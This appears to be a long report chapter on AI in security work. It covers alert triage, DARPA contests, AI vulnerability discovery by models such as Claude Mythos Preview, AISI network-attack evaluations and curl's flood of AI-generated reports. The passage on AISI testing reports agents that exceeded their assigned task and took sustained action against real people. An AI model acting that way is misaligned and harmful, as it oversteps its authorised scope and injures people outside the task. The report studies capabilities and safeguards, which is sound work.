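The interviews are better evidence of how analysts think than of how often alarms are wrong. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, and most of the centres were British. They also cite an earlier interview study whose participants did not consider false positives a major problem. The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may account for part of that disagreement, since an analyst who calls benign triggers "noise" will report fewer false positives.

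### Language models and triage

Vendors now sell language models for triage, the work of deciding which alarms are real and which matter. An assistant can summarise an alarm, collect the related logs and suggest an explanation. An agent can also close the alarm without human involvement. Both could supply some of the context that analysts in the Oxford interviews lacked, if given access to it.

Some of those analysts had also complained to Alahmadi and colleagues about tools that did not explain their alarms. A model that explains each verdict would be easier to review, although it can write a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

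Speed and accuracy are easy to advertise, but neither measures how many attacks an agent misses. The table compares three hypothetical agents at a centre that receives 1,000 alarms a day, five of them real attacks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Alarms left for staff each day | Attacks missed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alarm | 99.5% | 0 | 5 |
| Closes 99% of harmless alarms, keeps 60% of real ones | 98.8% | 13 | 2 |
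| Closes 95% of harmless alarms, keeps 90% of real ones | 95.0% | 54 | 0.5 |

The most accurate agent is useless, and the second most accurate misses four times as many attacks as the third. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the second most accurate agent cuts analysts' workload by almost 99%.

Real attacks may be far rarer than five in 1,000. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 million network alerts collected over four years from the security operations centre of a US supercomputing centre, or about 79,000 a day. It compares these with 227 reports of true attacks between 2002 and 2022, about 11 a year. If that rate held during the four years, there was roughly one attack for every 2.5 million alerts, though a single attack can cause many alerts. An agent that wrongly passed on one harmless alert in 1,000 would still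 send staff about 79 a day, while real attacks would occur about once a month.

Counting missed attacks also takes a lot of work, because they are among the alarms that nobody reads. The third agent in the table closes about 946 alarms a day and misses an attack every other day. If an analyst rechecked 50 randomly chosen closed alarms a day, finding one missed attack would take about 38 days on average. Staging attacks and counting how many the agent closes is faster. But the testers then choose the attacks, as they did in SRI's and Lincoln Laboratory's experiments, and the result depends on how closely those attacks resemble real ones.

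## Machines that find software flaws, 2016 to 2026

Besides detecting intrusions, AI can look for vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can use, so that developers can repair them first. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Developers have long searched for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Since 2016, two government contests and several companies have tested how much of the searching and repairing machines can do alone.

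### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, which had paid for Lincoln Laboratory's intrusion detection tests, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013. According to Brumley (2018), whose team won it, the agency hoped to do for computer security what an earlier contest had done for self-driving vehicles. It asked for machines that combined the speed and scale of automation with better reasoning than human experts. More than 100 US organisations registered, and DARPA cut the field to seven.

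DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed under the rules of a "capture the flag" tournament, in which teams of hackers take programs apart, look for hidden flaws and write repaired versions. They played 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA had commissioned the programs for the contest and ran them on a simplified operating system, so they were easier to analyse than ordinary software.

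A machine earned points for proving flaws and for protecting its own copies of the programs. DARPA multiplied those points by an availability score, which fell if the copies stopped working properly. A repair that broke a program could therefore lose the machine more points than the flaw would have. Communications of the ACM reported that Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points, and that the highest score was less than 11% above the lowest.

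Mayhem also did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. fuzyll (2016) pointed this out in *The Only Winning Move* after studying the raw data. An idle machine could still score well because leaving the programs alone kept them available, so the ranking is weak evidence of which machine was best at finding flaws.

Days later Mayhem became the first machine to enter the tournament at the DEF CON hacker conference, where it played against human teams. It finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, against 113,555 for the winners and 73,368 for the team just above it. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), also reported that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

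Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said the contest had given "clear proof of principle" for automated defence at machine speed (DARPA, 2016). The evidence supports that modest wording, because the machines had found and repaired flaws without help, but only in simplified software and less well than expert teams. Walker called the contest only a first step and wasn't surprised that Mayhem came last against those teams.

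### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA started a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). According to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source C and Java projects. Because the organisers planted new flaws in the code, they could calculate a detection rate. The table combines the counts from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

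| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These totals combine the work of all the teams, so no single system found all 54 flaws. The final also covered far more code, 54 million lines, with about one planted flaw per 770,000 lines.

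DARPA announced higher percentages for the final, with 86% of flaws found and 68% patched. Those figures fit the same counts divided by 63 flaws instead of 70. DARPA also described the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams had identified, but 43 of 54 would be 80%. The improvement since the semifinal is large on any of these calculations.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA counted any successful submission as a task, such as a proof that a flaw existed or a patch for it. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions. They found only 72 different flaws, 54 planted and 18 real, because several teams could succeed on the same one. The cost was therefore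 about $5,000 per different flaw. This is a fairer figure to compare with a bounty, although it leaves out the cost of building the systems.

The 18 real flaws are the best evidence that the systems work outside a staged test. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, six were in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and a project's maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. The teams wrote 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for real flaws, because the number remaining in the code is unknown.

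After the contest, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software and worked with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the offer ended in March 2026.

### What a machine can check

Searching code for flaws has the same base-rate problem as searching logs for intruders, because most code is harmless. But a machine can often check a reported flaw. If the report includes an input that should make the program fail, a computer can run the program with that input to test whether it does.

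Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 sections of code, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. It flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For each section it flags, it must then supply an input that crashes the program. Assume it succeeds for 60% of the real flaws it flagged, and that one false report in 1,000 passes this test by accident.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
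| True reports | 8 | 4.8 |
| False reports | 500 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 91% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 48% |

The check multiplies the odds that a report is true by 600 (0.6 ÷ 0.001). A second alarm about the same user rarely raises the odds that much, because false alarms about one person tend to recur. Running a program provides a different kind of evidence from reading its code, so the check can expose the reader's errors. It also takes almost no human time, so a developer can let the system make many more guesses.

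A suspicious login can't be checked by running something similar. If someone logs in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address, replaying the log shows the same login again but not who was typing, so the officer may have to call the account's owner to find out whether it was an intruder.

Crashes are especially good evidence of memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The tool AddressSanitizer checks for these errors as a program runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such bugs, found by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and that all 112 were real.

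The check discards true reports when the system cannot produce a working input, which lowered the detection rate. It also misses the many flaws that never cause a crash, such as one that lets a website's customer read another customer's records. A crash proves that a bug exists, but the bug may be useless to an attacker. A harmless crash resembles the benign triggers in security operations centres, where the alarm is correct but calls for no action.

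### Two experiments from 2025

Heelan (2025), a security researcher, used a language model without any automatic check in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He tested OpenAI's o3 model using several flaws he had already found in ksmbd, a part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. He sent o3 the code but gave it no tools to run anything. The model found a serious, previously unknown flaw, listed as CVE-2025-37899 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

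On any one attempt, o3 was much less reliable. Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899*, a page that collects posts about the flaw, includes a result from Heelan's benchmark, in which o3 found one of the known flaws in 8 of 100 runs. If each run has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of finding the flaw is 57% after 10 runs and 95% after 36. Repeated runs can thus turn a poor detector into a good one, unless the model misses a type of flaw every time.

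How much work repeated runs create depends on the number of false reports. If a quarter of the runs produced one, thirty-six runs would give about three true reports of the same flaw and nine false reports, and someone would have to read them all. If a machine could discard the false ones, the extra runs would require only computing time.

For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, asked two coding agents to find vulnerabilities in 11 open-source web applications. It reviewed the more than 400 reports by hand and counted the false ones. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, found 46 real vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's Codex found 21.

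Semgrep gave Claude Code a "true positive rate" of 14% and a "false positive rate" of 86%. The 14% is the precision, meaning the share of reports that were correct, and the 86% is the share that were false. Since 46 reports were correct, Claude Code made about 329 in total (46 ÷ 0.14).

| Agent | Real flaws | Precision | Reports (calculated) | False reports per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46 | 14% | 329 | 6.1 |
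| Codex | 21 | 18% | 117 | 4.6 |

Checking Claude Code's reports at 15 minutes each would take about 82 hours, or 1.8 hours for each real flaw, which is tedious but worthwhile if the flaws are serious. At Axelsson's base rate, an intrusion detector with the rates from SRI's Safeguard study would require about 210 hours of checking for each real attack.

The agents did best on flaws that let users see records or files they should not. Such flaws usually don't crash anything, so a person had to judge the reports. The results also varied between runs. On one application, the same instructions gave 3, 6 and then 11 findings, according to Semgrep's own summary. The agents' detection rate is unknown because nobody knew how many flaws the 11 applications contained.

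In June 2026 Semgrep published a broader benchmark that scores precision, detection rate, consistency and cost. *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that Semgrep's own product, which uses conventional analysis to direct a language model's search, found 3.5 times as many real flaws as a carefully instructed model, at similar precision. Semgrep designed both the benchmark and the winning product, so the result needs outside confirmation. The benchmark's measures are still better chosen than those in most vendors' claims.

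### Google's findings

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its security researchers and Google DeepMind, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program used in most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw before it reached a released version. There was little reason to doubt the claim, because it concerned a single flaw that the developers had already confirmed.

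In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities. It said that the agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, and that a human expert had checked each report before Google sent it. The announcement did not include the number of reports the experts rejected, so the agent's precision cannot be calculated from it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

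Anthropic made a much larger claim on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, states that the company's general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. It instead gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

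The announcement described three flaws that developers had already patched. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

The evidence for the thousands of other flaws was thinner. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company could not describe them. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. From this, Anthropic estimated that it had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. To make the claim checkable later, it published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the withheld reports. A hash can show that Anthropic had written a report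 by a certain date, but not that the report was correct.

Carlini and colleagues gave firmer evidence about exploits, whose success is easy to verify. They asked models to write working exploits for Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and the developers had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The total is the relevant price because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

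### What happened to the findings

Anthropic later published running totals for its search of open-source software. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which also counts findings by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
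| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Precision above 90% is far better than the 14% to 18% in Semgrep's study, though the kinds of flaw differ. It also means false reports were no longer the main obstacle. Between the two dates, Anthropic added about 91 candidates a day, while the firms reviewed about 27. At 27 a day, the 31,590 candidates still waiting in November would take more than three years to review. Anthropic sends some reports straight to maintainers without outside review, leaving the maintainers to check them.

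The precision figure is generous because it counts duplicates of known flaws and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. These are real bugs, but reporting them does not make anyone safer. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated one another.

The severity of reported flaws is less certain than their existence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were also of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings with those ratings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real and of high or critical severity. The estimate assumes that the reviewed findings were typical of the rest.

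*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public record nearly five months after the launch. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

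Garrity also doubted the claimed precision, because the record listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they appear, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits and refiles the report. But he found other discrepancies that are harder to explain, including a dashboard total of 421 patched flaws when the detailed record showed 202.

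Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the number of flaws found but thought there was "something fishy about the data", because maintainers had patched almost none of them and Anthropic would not release details. He wrote this in June, when most of the reports were still within the 90 days that researchers usually give developers before publishing. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. The low share reflects a shortage of people to write and test patches as well as the quality of the reports.

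The partners found many more flaws in their own software, over 10,000 of high or critical severity by Anthropic's count in May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. That figure deserves more weight than Anthropic's total because Mozilla's developers judged the flaws worth fixing.

### Epoch AI's review

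*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered finding flaws and exploiting them separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

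Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models. According to Epoch AI, this was because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the gap between them.

No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations were reporting. Among 21 notable organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in free computing, and searching with far more computing will find more flaws even with an older model.

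There was also evidence that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it if someone has already picked out the relevant code, so the claim is hard to judge without knowing how often the models also flagged harmless code. Better evidence comes from curl, where Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. That program had already been heavily checked, including with other AI tools. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to attack their systems), calls the curl result real but not decisive, since Firefox had shown the opposite pattern.

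Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Epoch thought the advantage probably lay in fewer false reports and better judgement about which flaws mattered. That could help a great deal, because human review is the slowest step. The two skills are also connected, since a model that can write a working exploit can use it to check its own reports.

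### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short puzzles in which the model must find and use a weakness in a single system. It also tests them on a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model must carry out a complete attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

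AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates how fast models are improving from the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to about 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and these models solved nearly all of them, so the set could no longer measure how far they exceeded the trends.

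Restricting one model only delays the spread of these skills. AISI (2026) found that models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run, trailed the best models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. This comparison did not cover the jump that came with Mythos Preview. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on tasks that included turning known vulnerabilities into exploits (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

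Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. Lincoln Laboratory had avoided this problem in 1998 by isolating its network, which made its test less realistic.

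The newest result is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

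Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network, since a model with a 78% chance of success in each run would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time. All the runs were on the same network, so they are weaker evidence about others. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit such behaviour in the public version of the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two further caveats, that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. On a real network, an intrusion detector and its analysts would have had that long to notice the attack, though the analysts would have had to pick out the right alarm.

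## What maintainers received from AI, 2023 to 2026

Most figures on AI bug-finding come from the organisations that ran the searches. Maintainers see only the reports, and the curl project has kept an unusually full record of them. curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, publishes security reports, including the wrong ones, once his team has dealt with them, and often writes about the totals.

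### Invented reports

In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. Stenberg counted 64 vulnerabilities (15%) and 77 ordinary bugs (19%), so about two thirds were neither. The team had usually been able to dismiss the bad reports quickly, because their senders had typically searched the code for a suspicious pattern and submitted whatever turned up.

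Language models made bad reports look credible. On 28 December 2023 a user reported a memory error in the part of curl that handles WebSocket, a type of two-way connection. The report was neat and well written, and it included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, then asked the reporter where it was. The reporter's answers contained more made-up details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He could not be sure that a language model had written it, but an earlier reporter had admitted using Google's Bard, which had combined details of several old flaws into an invented one.

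Some reports came with fake evidence. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examined one in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session was made up, including the contents of the processor's registers. A reported crash is good evidence of a flaw only if the recipient can reproduce it, and trying to do so takes time.

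By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's security reports to curl had turned out to be real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). About 20% were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for unchecked machine output. Three or four of the security team's seven members looked at each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. At those rates, a report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work, and the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up their whole week's time.

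About three quarters of the reports were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, so obvious slop does not explain the whole drop in quality. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but they hid it better. He also thought that researchers might already have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years.

The worst weeks came at the end of 2025. In his weekly email of 20 December, Stenberg counted twelve submissions on HackerOne and no confirmed vulnerabilities, though some good reports arrived by email. The next week there were nine submissions, one of them real. In his email of 27 December, he complained that AI made almost every report longer than necessary, and mentioned one of 736 lines.

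During the same months, AI tools gave the project useful results. Two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, had run AI tools on curl and sent the project 809 possible problems. The team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, roughly 120, according to Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025. That precision is no better than the bounty's before 2024, and most of the problems were ordinary bugs. But the list came from people who would discuss the findings, and the team could work through it at its own pace, as the NADIR staff at Los Alamos had done with their weekly reports.

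### The turn in early 2026

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and his email of 12 February 2026 noted that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still slop. GitHub turned out to lack functions the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and label them as invalid. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne without the rewards.

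Reports then became more numerous and much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that almost every reporter now used AI. The table gives his figures for the whole period.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415, or fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
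| Week to 20 December 2025 | 12 on HackerOne | none |
| April 2026 | about 8 a week (one every 20 hours) | 15% to 16% |
| July 2026 | none, because the project accepted no reports | none |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |

When someone asked on social media what the project had changed in March, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That is not quite right, because the project had ended its rewards a month earlier, which gave people less reason to send in guesses for money. But the end of the rewards cannot explain why more reports arrived than before, or why other projects saw the same improvement. Better tools probably explain most of the good reports, and the end of the rewards may explain part of the drop in bad ones.

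In April Stenberg also wrote that slop was no longer a problem, but it had not disappeared. In August the team banned a researcher whose AI had, in Stenberg's (2026) judgement, grossly misled him.

The number of real vulnerabilities rose faster than Stenberg had predicted. In April 2026 he expected curl to publish close to 50 that year. In an email of 12 June he raised the forecast to more than 70 and noted that the project would publish more in six months than in the previous three years combined. Curl disclosed 18 with its release later that month, and Stenberg (2026) reported that this was a record for one release and that the year's total was already a record. Every vulnerability that curl published between late 2023 and September 2026 was of low or medium severity, but in October Stenberg announced 22 more, including one of high severity.

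### Correct reports that are not vulnerabilities

A real defect is a vulnerability only if it lets someone do harm that users are not already expected to guard against. Stenberg gave an example from 2022, before language models were involved. If a server closed a certain type of connection mid-message, curl failed to notice and kept checking it, using processor time indefinitely. The reporter argued that a hostile server could do this on purpose. Stenberg replied that any server can already make a transfer last forever by sending nothing, so the bug seriously affected only programs that had set no time limit and so had accepted endless transfers. He fixed it as a bug, and the reporter disagreed with that classification.

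A machine could confirm the endless loop by running the program, but that would not settle the dispute, which depends on what the curl project promises its users and how they use curl. In his October talk, Stenberg described AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview also overreported vulnerabilities in curl. In May 2026 the project received the results of a scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed with one, of low severity, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives.

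Suppose a scanner reports 45 vulnerabilities in a program, and the maintainers confirm five of them and classify another 36 as ordinary bugs. Then 41 of the reports (91%) describe a real defect, but only five (11%) describe a vulnerability. Security analysts have the same difficulty with benign triggers, which are correct alarms that require no action.

Experts also find it hard to judge whether a bug is a vulnerability. In April the curl team confirmed a vulnerability, then decided it was only a bug. The decision matters because publishing a vulnerability means asking everyone who uses curl to update, and Stenberg argues that false warnings hurt users.

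Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work because someone has to read each one closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate. People who run similar tools on the same code tend to find the same flaws, and Stenberg noticed that curl now received very detailed duplicates of a kind that people would not have written independently.

### Why better reports take longer

A report of a real flaw takes longer to handle than an invented one, which ends with a rejection. Stenberg said the team has to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a detailed public notice, and discuss all of this with the reporter and each other. In his October talk, he said each issue takes hours to days. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw, and the reports rarely include one.

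Scanning code with AI costs much less than reviewing the findings. Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security software, and its example assumes that staff would spend equally long on every finding. A company could cut the bill by reviewing the 1,000 high-severity findings first, but only if the tool rated severity reliably.

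In late May Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had worried about his working hours for the first time. The team then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Its members feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but only seven came in the first week. By early September the queue was long again, and Stenberg's email of 5 September 2026 attributed most of it to Aisle, an example of how much one company with a good tool can affect a small project's workload.

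### Maintainers and security officers

Stenberg's team faced the same problem as the security officer in Axelsson's example: machines could produce suspicions much faster than people could check them. But for Stenberg's team, precision improved within months. The share of reports that described a vulnerability rose from about 5% in 2025 to about 15% in April 2026.

The improvement did not reduce the work, because the number of reports doubled at the same time. If the team received four reports a week in 2025, for example, it would have received eight a week in the spring of 2026.

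| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 4 | 8 |
| Vulnerabilities a week | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Other reports a week | 3.8 | 6.8 |

The team received six times as many real vulnerabilities, but also about 80% more reports that did not describe vulnerabilities. Many of these were still useful. Stenberg wrote in April that the share of reports describing an ordinary bug had also risen significantly. An intrusion detector's false alarm, by contrast, is usually of no use to a security officer.

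Maintainers can also stop taking reports for a while, which is riskier for a security officer. An officer who ignores alarms for a month may miss a break-in that cannot be undone, whereas a flaw in curl is still there a month later, and someone will probably report it again. The pause did carry a risk, because attackers can run the same tools and may find the flaw first. Stenberg did not expect it to have caused serious harm, but said that nobody knew yet. Fixing a flaw also ends all reports of it, much as repairing one faulty computer ended a stream of alarms in Julisch's work at IBM.

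### Is curl typical?

curl was probably not typical in the years of invented reports. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Their volume stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg did not know why curl suffered more. The project's fame and its rewards may have attracted people looking for easy money, but the other projects paid rewards too.

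The later wave of good reports was much more widespread. When Stenberg asked other developers in April 2026, people from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and git, said they saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and developers with the same problem were more likely to answer. Software companies' own figures also show more fixes. By Stenberg's October count, Google fixed 127 security flaws in one spring Chrome update, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20.

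The results of individual scans varied more. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release after using Mythos Preview, while the same model found one in curl. Stenberg had already used AI tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI on curl, which led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before the scan, so fewer flaws remained for Mythos Preview to find. He concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, but acknowledged that he could speak only for curl. He considered all modern AI analysers far better than the older kind and thought any project that had not used one would probably find a huge number of flaws if it did.

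Some users of these tools now try to reduce the burden on maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which the security company's engineers used OpenAI's models on open-source software and worked directly with its maintainers. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes. One engineer spent a week on curl and produced 22 findings. The curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and found that the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

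### Can AI write the fixes?

If AI could also write reliable patches, maintainers would have less to do for each report. 1Password, best known for its password manager, tested this on difficult cases in 2026. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author of the study, explained its design in an interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). The researchers chose six vulnerabilities with an average severity score above 9 out of 10. All were less than about two months old, so that the models could not have learned the published fixes in training. The researchers also considered whether a fix touched more than one file. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to CyberScoop.

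Of the patches, 26.0% completely removed the vulnerability without materially changing how the program behaved. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the rest of the breakdown.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
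| Left at least one way to exploit the vulnerability | 49.3% |
| Introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability and added further ways to exploit it | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the study's failure rate of 53.9%, apart from rounding. More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning they did not fully address the underlying problem.

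Trail of Bits criticized 1Password's study in September. It pointed out that some of the prompts had told the models to apply a wrong fix or had forbidden them to test their work, and that the models had run only at their default reasoning settings, not the highest. After excluding cases in which the model seemed to have used the project's own published fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for software developers, describes both the study and the critique.

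The 86% from Trail of Bits is how often a patch passes one automatic check, while the 26% from 1Password is an estimate of how often a maintainer could accept the patch unchanged. Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw by two routes, and the supplied exploit uses the first. Trail of Bits would count a patch that closes only the first route as a success, but 1Password would count it as a failure. They would also disagree about a patch that closes both routes by switching off a feature people need, because 1Password requires the program to keep working as before.

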